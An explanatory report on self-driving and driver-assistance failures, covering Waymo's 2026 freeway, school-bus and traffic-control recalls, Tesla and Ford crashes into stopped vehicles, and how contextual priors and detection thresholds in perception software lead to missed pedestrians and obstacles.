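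The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three cars in the 9 November incidents entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

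The next day, a Waymo robotaxi tried to overtake police vehicles during a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers recounts that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The software may have treated the police vehicles as slow traffic to pass, but nobody has published an explanation.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The order covers both testing and passenger service, and will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company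 then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, although the order applied only in California.

Waymo replied that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving and that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The absence of collisions and injuries matters, but it is weak reassurance because a car travelling at speed through a work zone is dangerous whether or not a worker is in its path.

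On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including those with its newer sixth-generation system. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the words to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing. At the end of November, Waymo still had no software remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim.

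### Does it work to fix one case at a time?

Waymo had tried three times to solve the problem while keeping its cars on freeways, first with measures after the April incidents, then with the June repair, and finally with the update of 6 November. These were clearly not sufficient, though the June repair may have helped. There were thirteen incidents in spring and eleven in autumn, when Waymo was running more vehicles. Nobody has published how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after the repair, so the incident rates cannot be compared.

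One explanation is that several different faults can cause a car to enter a construction zone. It can miss a sign on a ramp, misread a row of cones, or see the cones but give another hazard priority. Correcting one fault leaves the others in place, and engineers who study recent incidents tend to find only the faults that caused them.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows the same difficulty without any unusual object. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the company's cars stopped or began to stop, but sometimes set off again too early. The software had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. After an update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was obstructing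 the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

The older feature had not caused this problem before the August 2025 update, which improved one part of the system. After that change, the reasonable expectation that a bus needs a clear road led vehicles to drive past children. Waymo counted twelve citations and no collisions from the fault. By 17 November 2025, it had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they prioritized staying stopped for a school bus.

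NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* states that most of the incidents reported in the agency's investigation happened after that date. The agency has opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) dates the announcement to 9 November 2026, the same week that California lost patience with the freeway repairs.

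One later incident had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo robotaxi that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Michigan, a person who advises the software. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi.

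The November software fix dealt with cars that moved to get out of the way. According to the NTSB, it did not address wrong answers from a human. The car had apparently been uncertain and asked for help, as a cautious design usually should, but the software acted on the wrong answer while the signals were still active.

Waymo's second recall of 19 November 2026 concerned police and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have treated the officer's directions as no longer in force once it lost sight of the officer, but the published accounts do not settle this. Waymo completed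 the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

One advantage of case-by-case repair is that Waymo can change its whole fleet within weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain a population of human drivers. None of its later recalls described here concerns a pole or a towed pickup, but those situations are so uncommon that a few years without a repeat would prove little. Waymo had issued six recalls by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and the two in November bring the total to at least eight. The repairs have a poor record on hazards common enough to test them, such as work zones and school buses.

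Restricting where the cars drive is the only measure that reliably stops a particular failure. However, passengers lose the faster route, and some of their trips move to city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

### Should the car in Santa Monica have expected a child?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the school and the car. Five southbound vehicles were queueing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, walked or ran around its front, and crossed the road quickly behind a large SUV. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries.

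Like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the girl was crossing midblock. But this car responded before hitting her, and no agency has found that it detected her late or mispredicted her path. She came from the car's left and had crossed most of its width when it hit her, so a slightly slower car might have missed her. The dispute is over the speed the software had chosen earlier for driving past a line of cars that could hide a child.

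NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the robotaxi used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. It lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A speed rule that followed the signs exactly would have allowed it to accelerate there, even though children also cross beyond the 15 mph zone.

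Speed makes a large difference at this range. Once fully braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 4.1 metres to stop from 17 miles per hour but only 1.4 metres from 10. A slower car also travels less far while the software reacts and the brakes build up force. Waymo has argued that a human driver would have hit the girl harder, but comparing reactions does not answer NHTSA's question about how fast to approach.

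There are strong reasons to expect her, since midblock crossings are common outside schools in the morning and a queue of family cars is an obvious place for one to start. But parked and queueing vehicles hide potential pedestrians on almost every city street, and a robotaxi that slowed to walking pace beside all of them would obstruct traffic. Robotaxis should instead slow down more where the context makes a child likely. To do that, the software would have to use its contextual expectations, this time as a reason for caution about something it cannot yet see.

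Neither agency has published a conclusion. The NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March 2026 does not give the impact speed or the moment when the girl became visible. Claims Journal mentioned both investigations in late November but reported no findings.

### The cases compared

"Cause not reported" means Waymo left the filing's cause field empty or entered "NR". In those rows, the failed step comes from Waymo's description of the defect.

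| Case | Hazard | Unusual feature | Failed step | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, March 2023 | Articulated bus slowing ahead | Rear section hid the front section | Predicting | New software |
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Woman whom another car had thrown into its path | She was on the ground, in front of and then under the car | Noticing where she was, then planning: the car pulled over | Software keeps the car stationary after such a crash |
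| Waymo, Phoenix, December 2023 | Pickup on tow | Backwards, at an angle and across two lanes | Predicting; cause not reported | New software |
| Waymo, Phoenix, May 2024 | Utility pole | Inside the road boundary, with no mapped hard edge | Weighing: low damage score; cause not reported | New software and map edges |
| Waymo, 2022 to 2024 | Gates and chains | Barriers across the car's path | Noticing or weighing; cause not reported | New software |
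| Waymo, school buses, from September 2025 | Children near a stopped bus | Car judged that it was impeding a priority vehicle | Predicting, then weighing; cause not reported | New software; NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | Child crossing midblock | She emerged from between queueing vehicles | None established; both investigations were open in November 2026 | None announced |
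| Waymo, flooded roads, recall of May 2026 | Deep water on faster roads | Water made an ordinary lane impassable | Weighing: the car slowed but might not stop | Interim weather limits and map updates |
| Waymo, freeways, April and May 2026 | Active work zones | Signs and cones overrode the usual lanes | Noticing, weighing or both; cause not reported | New software, better use of planned closures, more remote help |
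| Waymo, freeways, October and November 2026 | Closed lanes | Same as in the spring | Noticing and avoiding | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a remedy |
| Waymo, manual traffic control, recall of November 2026 | Intersection under an officer's direction | Something briefly hid the officer | Unclear from published accounts | New software |

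## Why do driver-assistance systems hit stopped and crossing vehicles?

Driver-assistance systems have repeatedly driven into stopped vehicles at full speed without braking, sometimes on clear nights with hundreds of metres of open road ahead. One reason is that engineers deliberately designed many systems to give little weight to stationary objects, because on a fast road most of these are signs, bridges and barriers. The driver is left to brake in the rare case that the object is a car. Some manufacturers also built their systems mainly for traffic moving in the same direction, so these systems can fail when a lorry crosses the road.

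### Why radar discounts objects that stand still

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car behind slower traffic. It usually relies on radar to measure closing speed. If a car is travelling at 75 mph, a lorry ahead doing 60 approaches at 15 mph, while every sign, guardrail and bridge approaches at 75, so the software can easily separate moving traffic from the background. But a stopped car also approaches at 75 mph, so its closing speed does not distinguish it from a sign.

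A stopped vehicle's position could distinguish it from the background, but ordinary car radar locates objects coarsely. A radar that can separate objects 3 degrees apart resolves only about 6 metres at a distance of 120 metres, which is wider than a lane. Many radars measure height even less well, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it. A lorry crossing at a right angle is also hard to distinguish from the background, because radar measures speed only towards or away from the car. The lorry's sideways motion adds almost nothing to that speed, so the lorry appears to approach as fast as stationary objects do.

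Cruise control also has to start braking early, because it normally brakes gently. Slowing at 3 m/s², a car needs about 187 metres to stop from 75 mph. Its sensors identify objects least reliably at that distance.

Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, is one example. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, even when the sensors detect them. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph. Ford explained that the sensors might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for vehicles, and that sudden needless braking would affect the traffic behind.

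The rule counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The software therefore still treats a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford as a vehicle, but treats one that broke down a minute before the Ford arrived as part of the background. This is a simple contextual prior, and it is correct on most journeys.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, ought to cover the gap. Ford's version can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but it brakes only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The rating tests of the time did not require them to. American organisations tested emergency braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph and their European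 counterpart at up to about 50 mph, and Ford's car did well in both. The tests also covered only rear-end collisions, so a system could score well without recognising a lorry from the side.

### Two crossing lorries and a crash barrier

The NTSB investigated three fatal crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something its collision-avoidance functions were not built to detect. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning left across the highway. The car's warning and braking functions were for rear-end collisions, and the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote at the time that the radar filtered out anything resembling an overhead sign, to avoid false braking.

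The agency blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. The Tesla driver had enough distance to see the lorry and react. Autopilot checked his attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, and it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was engaged on that trip.

Nearly three years later, in March 2019, a Model 3 drove under a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, at about 69 mph. The car's driver, who also died, had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at such speeds. The NTSB found that the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry. This time it named as a contributing factor Tesla's failure to restrict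 Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, which did not include highways where lorries pull out of driveways.

In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Tesla's Autopilot mistakenly steered a Model X out of its freeway lane and into the paved triangle between the freeway and an exit ramp. A crash attenuator, a crushable structure that protects cars from the concrete barrier behind it, stood at the end of the triangle. Tesla had designed the collision-avoidance functions to detect vehicles, not attenuators, so the car gave no warning and did not brake. Because the cruise control detected nothing ahead, it accelerated the car towards the 75 mph the driver had set, and the car hit the attenuator at about 71 mph. The driver had probably been playing a game on his phone.

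An earlier crash had crushed the attenuator, and the state had not yet repaired it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if it had been in working order. The damage does not explain the lack of braking, however, because the system was not designed to detect intact attenuators either. The car, not the attenuator, was in an unusual place, and there is little reason to design a system to check for attenuators ahead if it is built on the assumption that the car is in its lane.

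### From parked fire engines to inattentive drivers

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot because Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles. The agency had identified 11 crashes since 2018 at scenes where first responders were using flashing lights or other warnings, and one person had died (Krisher, 2021). By June 2022 the count had risen to 16, including crashes into trucks with warning signs (Fortune, 2022).

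These vehicles are large, brightly lit and easy for an attentive person to see, so the obvious question was why Autopilot did not respond to them. The investigation ended up answering a different one. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case in April 2024, describes a review of 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

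- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or reduce the collision.
- In 145, the car left the road where the surface was slippery.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the stronger warnings worked.

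The recall did not change what the cars could detect. That is defensible if the driver is the main safeguard, but a Tesla with better warnings may be as likely as before to miss a parked fire engine. The 211 crashes include collisions with moving vehicles and other obstacles, so the total does not show how often Autopilot missed stopped vehicles. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven on Autopilot.

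NHTSA's main open inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian on an Arizona interstate in November 2023. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

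Glare and dust are common and can hide a vehicle even where the software would expect one. The inquiry is therefore more relevant to reliance on a single type of sensor than to contextual priors. The two problems can combine, however, because a camera-only system has no other type of sensor to confirm a faint shape in an unlikely place.

Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. A separate NHTSA inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns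 FSD's traffic violations, mostly at intersections.

### Two Fords that did not brake

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was going about 75 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The road was straight and lit, the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and the car was visible from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds, away. The Ford's driver had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about one second in total.

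Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. One car had apparently broken down and the other had stopped to help. The Mach-E was traveling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Its driver was drunk and probably using her phone, which she held in front of her so that the car's monitoring camera registered her as watching the road.

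The second Ford recorded what its sensors detected in the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, the system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. It then detected no vehicle in its path until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it registered a stationary one about 49 feet ahead. The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks this detection came from the radar. Confidence in the detection was too low to trigger emergency braking. The software requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for a driver to react.

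Even if the system had detected the hazard earlier, the cruise control would not have responded at that speed. Emergency braking could have, and it could have saved lives even without stopping the car. The NTSB calculated that braking hard from 146 feet away would cut the impact speed from 74 mph to about 39 mph. According to a study of rear-end crashes that the NTSB cites, that reduction lowers the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

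The NTSB identified the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it instead criticised Ford for letting BlueCruise run so far above the speed limit.

NHTSA had upgraded its own investigation of about 129,000 Mach-Es in January 2025. It had found two more collisions involving BlueCruise-equipped Mach-Es, neither fatal, and many complaints that Ford's cruise control had not slowed for stopped or slow vehicles. That June, NHTSA requested more data from Ford in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). According to Shepardson, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the NTSB announced its findings in 2026.

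The problem extends beyond large carmakers. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which owners add to their cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes under investigation were into stopped vehicles.

### Is it enough that the driver must watch?

Manufacturers say that driver-assistance systems are not supposed to catch every hazard. Ford tells drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times. After the NTSB's findings, a Ford spokesperson told CNN (in a story carried by KTVZ) that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla went further and told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it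 is suitable.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided both Ford crashes. The drivers ahead of the two Fords steered around the stopped cars, although one then lost control and hit the barriers. Drunk driving is also dangerous in any car. But the lack of a malfunction is a weak defence when the complaint is about the design. Ford's cruise control worked as designed, and Ford did not specifically say in the manual that it would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

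The NTSB replies that automation complacency, which also played a part in Tempe, is foreseeable, so manufacturers have to design for it. Warnings do little to prevent it. Ford's monitoring system alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, in which time a car at 75 mph travels about 170 metres. A brief glance at the road reset the timer.

The driver, who serves as the system's backup, may have the same weakness. The NTSB notes that drivers on a nearly empty highway at night do not expect a stopped car. It cites a laboratory study in which people watching very short clips of driving missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 per cent of the clips contained a hazard. Real drivers get a longer look, so that figure does not apply to the road. Still, drivers are less useful as a backup if they tend to fail in the same situations as the system.

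An IIHS study that the NTSB cites found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation than in similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. A lower rate would have strengthened the defence. The study covered older models from two manufacturers, so it is weak evidence about the newest systems.

Limits on where a system works are a better safeguard than instructions to drivers, but they solve only part of the problem. After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using these systems in conditions they were not designed for. Ford, which was not one of the six, restricts hands-free BlueCruise to mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. This rules out most crossing traffic and would have excluded a road like the one in Delray Beach. But it does not address the risk of hitting stopped vehicles, and both Ford crashes happened on approved roads. It also steers hands-free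 use, which Ford allows at up to 80 mph, towards roads where speeds are high enough that the cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles.

A lower maximum speed would help more, although a car driving 60 mph on a 70 mph road also creates some risk. The NTSB recommended that federal guidelines tie maximum speeds to what the whole system can handle. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is active, to curb speeding and to improve its driver monitoring. It did not directly ask Ford to make the cruise control respond to stationary vehicles at highway speed.

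### How this differs from a robotaxi

A robotaxi developer cannot choose to have the vehicle ignore stopped cars when it is traveling above 65 mph, because nobody inside will brake if the system doesn't. Many robotaxis also carry lidar, whereas the Mach-E has a forward camera and five radars, and newer Teslas have only cameras. Lidar measures objects in three dimensions, which makes it much easier to tell a stopped car from a sign. Software can still misinterpret what lidar detects, as it did in the Tempe crash.

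In a privately owned car, false alarms also affect a driver who paid for the feature and can switch it off. Hands-free BlueCruise, for example, requires a subscription. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid needless braking, as well as the safety reason that Ford gave. But customers also notice when the system fails to brake, and the complaints to Ford and NHTSA often describe drivers having to brake hard because the cruise control unexpectedly did not.

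Robotaxi companies also learn about their crashes much sooner than makers of driver-assistance systems do. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted it. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of FSD crashes. A manufacturer cannot correct software that contributed to a crash it does not know about, so even fixing problems case by case, as Waymo does, is harder for driver-assistance systems.

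## Why do perception systems rely on context, and how does that cause misses?

Ford's engineers wrote their assumption about stationary vehicles as a rule with a speed threshold, which investigators could read, whereas a neural network spreads similar assumptions across millions of learned numbers. Developers accept these assumptions because many objects on the road are too small, dark or half-hidden to identify on their own. A distant pedestrian at night can look much like a post or a bin, and the kerb, lane markings and nearby buildings usually help the system identify it correctly.

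### Blurred cars and misplaced fire hydrants

*Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba and Sinha, 2001) demonstrates the effect of context with a blurred street scene. Viewers described one dark shape as a car. When the same shape was rotated 90 degrees, they described it as a pedestrian, because cars do not stand on end in the street. In a sharp image, viewers recognised the rotated car, so context matters most when the object itself is hard to see.

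The two researchers also built a program that used a photograph's general layout to predict whether people, furniture, vehicles or vegetation were present. It reduced each picture to a few dozen numbers describing the coarse arrangement of edges and textures, without trying to recognise any object. Its predictions were right 82 per cent of the time overall, and 95 per cent on the half of the pictures where it was most confident. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as predicting people in an empty kitchen.

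Context was used partly to save computing. If the layout of a scene made an object very improbable, the program could rule the object out without searching the image for it. This shortcut is sensible for sorting photographs but dangerous in a car, because the software never examines the evidence that could show the object is there. If context only lowered the object's score, strong evidence could still outweigh it.

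People also pay a price for using context. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, told 96 students the name of an object, showed them a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then marked a position in it. The students had to say whether the named object had been there. They missed 24.9 per cent of objects in normal settings and 45.0 per cent of objects that broke one or more of five rules about how things usually appear:

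- **Support:** objects rest on surfaces.
- **Interposition:** a solid object hides what is behind it.
- **Probability:** a fire hydrant seldom appears in a kitchen.
- **Position:** a hydrant in a street stands on the sidewalk, not on top of a mailbox.
- **Size:** a hydrant is smaller than a building.

Breaking the position rule hurt detection as much as breaking the probability rule. Position is the closer parallel to a midblock crossing, since a pedestrian belongs in a street scene but is less expected in a traffic lane. The students detected normal objects equally well whether or not something else in the drawing was out of place. They had evidently understood the scene, but this either made the misplaced object harder to detect or didn't help.

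### How much evidence does an unlikely place demand?

Bayes' rule shows how an expectation and new evidence should combine. In odds form it is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds that a pedestrian is present come from the setting. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sensor evidence is if a pedestrian is present than if nobody is. Multiplying the two gives the odds that a pedestrian is present given that evidence.

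Suppose, for illustration, that a camera records a faint upright shape that is 1,000 times more likely to appear if a pedestrian is there than if not. At a crosswalk, pedestrians occupy 1 in 100 of the positions the software checks, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The shape raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of 0.91. Midblock on a dark road, pedestrians occupy only 1 in 5,000 positions, so the same shape gives odds of 1,000 to 4,999, a probability of 0.17. A system that reports pedestrians only above a probability of 0.5 will report the one at the crosswalk but miss the one midblock.

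If the prior is accurate, the figure of 0.17 is correct, and five out of six such shapes midblock are something else. The mistake is the threshold, because 0.5 makes sense only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, the system should react when the expected harm of ignoring the shape, 100 × p, is greater than the expected harm of reacting to nothing, 1 × (1 − p). That happens when p is above 1/101, or about 0.01. With this threshold, the system reports both pedestrians.

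A lower threshold can't compensate for a prior that is badly wrong. Suppose the developer recorded its training data mostly by day on streets with sidewalks, and the network in effect learned that a pedestrian occupies 1 midblock position in 500,000. The same evidence then gives a probability of only 0.002 that a pedestrian is present, and the system misses the pedestrian again.

| Setting and prior | Probability after the evidence | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.01 |
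|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, 1 in 100 | 0.91 | Reported | Reported |
| Midblock, 1 in 5,000 | 0.17 | Missed | Reported |
| Midblock, 1 in 500,000 (learned from thin data) | 0.002 | Missed | Missed |

A perception network can easily learn by accident to treat midblock pedestrians as nearly impossible. If pedestrians appeared at 1 in 5,000 midblock positions, a developer who collected data from 15,000 positions would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of recording no pedestrians. Their absence from that sample would show only that they are uncommon there, but a network that fits its training data closely may give them a probability near zero.

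A wrong prior often delays detection instead of preventing it. If a second camera frame supplied independent evidence of the same strength, the odds in the worst case would rise to about 2 to 1, well above either threshold. In practice, successive frames share the same darkness and awkward angle, so the evidence builds up more slowly. The car in the opening example had just under four seconds to start braking, and every extra frame the software needs uses up some of that time.

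The right threshold also depends on how the car reacts. At a probability of 0.17, five out of six reactions would be false alarms. That is acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator, but not if it brakes hard in fast traffic, so hard braking should require a higher probability. At the crosswalk, the prior of 1 in 100 is just above the threshold of about 0.01 before the camera has recorded anything. This is why it makes sense to slow down where people are likely to appear, as a careful driver does outside a school.

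This example assumes that location changes only the prior. Torralba and Sinha point out that an object's appearance can also depend on its surroundings, such as the lighting, so the likelihood ratio may change too. The results of Biederman and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in people. The students missed more misplaced objects and also raised slightly more false alarms, by 2.7 percentage points. Mere reluctance to report misplaced objects would have reduced false alarms, so the students had become worse at telling whether the object was there. If a network has the same weakness and its likelihood ratio for the midblock pedestrian is only 40 instead of 1,000, the probability falls to 0.008. The system then misses the pedestrian even with an accurate prior and a threshold of 0.01.

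### How does context enter a model?

Few perception networks calculate a prior as a separate number. Older detectors judged each small window of an image more or less by itself. In a modern network, the receptive field (the area of the image that can influence a given output) usually extends well beyond the object. Many networks also have attention layers, which let any part of the image affect the interpretation of any other part. Training rewards correct answers regardless of which pixels produced them, so a network may come to rely on the painted stripes under a pedestrian's feet as well as on the pedestrian.

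An object's position in the image can also stand in for a measurement. A single camera does not measure distance directly, but software can estimate it in two ways. If it knows an object's real size, it can use how large the object looks. If it knows the camera's height above a flat road, it can use how far below the horizon the object touches the ground:

distance = focal length × camera height ÷ distance below the horizon in the image

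According to *GVDepth* (2024), the second method is appealing for vehicles because the camera stays at the same height, while the typical size of objects varies between environments.

To find out whether one network judged distance by an object's size or by its position in the image, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into street photographs. The estimated distance stayed the same when they changed only a car's size, but changed roughly as it should when they changed only its vertical position. The network had learned to use position and ignore size. When the researchers pasted in a fridge and a dog, the network's depth map showed flat road where they stood, even though position should in principle work for any object on the road, including one the network has never encountered. They found that the network needed a strong edge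 where an object met the ground. The study covers only one early-generation network, but the failure is serious because a planner that used this depth map would have treated the space as clear.

Some designers deliberately build in expectations about position. In segmentation, a network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Choi, Kim and Choo (2020), in *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*, found that road made up 87.9 per cent of the pixels in the bottom third of street images and 0.006 per cent in the top third. They added a small module that summarises each horizontal band of the image, then strengthens or weakens the network's features according to height. The module improved accuracy in every type of network they tried, with little extra computation. Because the network could tie objects too closely to positions, they randomly shifted the height information during training.

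A prior about an object's height in the image is probably a minor problem for midblock crossings, because a pedestrian in a traffic lane and one on the sidewalk appear at about the same height if they are equally far away. Torralba's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare make a related point that, in layered scenes, the location of one object constrains the height of similar objects in the image, but not how far left or right they are. A height prior is more likely to cause trouble with a steep hill, an overturned lorry or a load hanging from a crane. Ordinary street images will contain few of these, so a benchmark score averaged over such images will tend to improve with the prior without showing the misses it causes.

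Developers can also train a detector for one place. Robotaxis drive the same streets repeatedly, so this is more practical for them than for privately owned cars. In *What Makes a Place?*, Hawke, Bewley and Posner (2017) recorded two laps of a one-kilometre route in Oxford. For each image on one lap, they trained a simple pedestrian detector on the nearest images from the other lap. The table shows average precision, a score that accounts for both missed pedestrians and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

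| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Simple detector, trained on general images | 0.483 |
| Much slower neural network, trained on general images | 0.588 |
| Simple detector, fitted to the nearest image | 0.622 |
| Simple detector, fitted to the nearest 10 or 100 images | 0.689 |
| Simple detector, fitted to the nearest 1,000 images | 0.450 |
| Simple detector, fitted to a full lap | 0.305 |

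A simple detector cannot separate pedestrians from every possible background, but it can separate them from the walls and trees on one short stretch of road. Its accuracy fell when the stretch was too long. The example pedestrians came from a general dataset and only the background came from the route, so the detectors learned what each place looked like but not where people usually stood. Used this way, knowledge of a place could make an unexpected pedestrian easier to notice. However, the two laps were consecutive, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detectors would work after the season changed or road works altered the background.

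Path prediction often uses context from the map. In a common design, the software lists the places a road user might be heading for, such as the end of a lane or the far side of a crosswalk, then gives each goal a probability and calculates a path to it. This excludes many absurd forecasts, such as a car driving through a building. But a goal missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. The system then needs another way to forecast the movement, such as the measured velocity that Uber's software could fall back on. Ford's rule for stationary vehicles at high speed also works like a prior of zero.

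### How can a system count one assumption twice?

A system with separate detection, prediction and planning software may apply the same expectation at each step. Each step can look reasonable when developers test it alone, but the combined effect may be far too strong.

In the midblock example, the detector gives the pedestrian a probability of 0.17 (the numbers are again illustrative), which already accounts for how rare pedestrians are there. The predictor should therefore estimate how likely a person is to walk into the car's path, given that they are in the road. If that probability is 0.5, the probability of a conflict is 0.17 × 0.5, or about 0.08, and a planner with a threshold of 0.01 reacts.

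Suppose the predictor's developers trained it on everyone recorded along that stretch of road. Most were on the sidewalk, and only 1 in 50 crossed. If the predictor applies that figure to a person who is already in the road, the probability of a conflict falls to 0.17 × 0.02, or about 0.003, and the planner does nothing. The system has counted the rarity of midblock crossings twice, lowering both the probability that the person is there and the probability that the person will cross.

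The planner can make this worse by dividing the risk by ten wherever the map shows no crosswalk, which gives about 0.0003. A better detector would not solve the problem, because even a detection probability of 0.9 instead of 0.17 would give only 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ 10, or 0.0018, which is still below the threshold.

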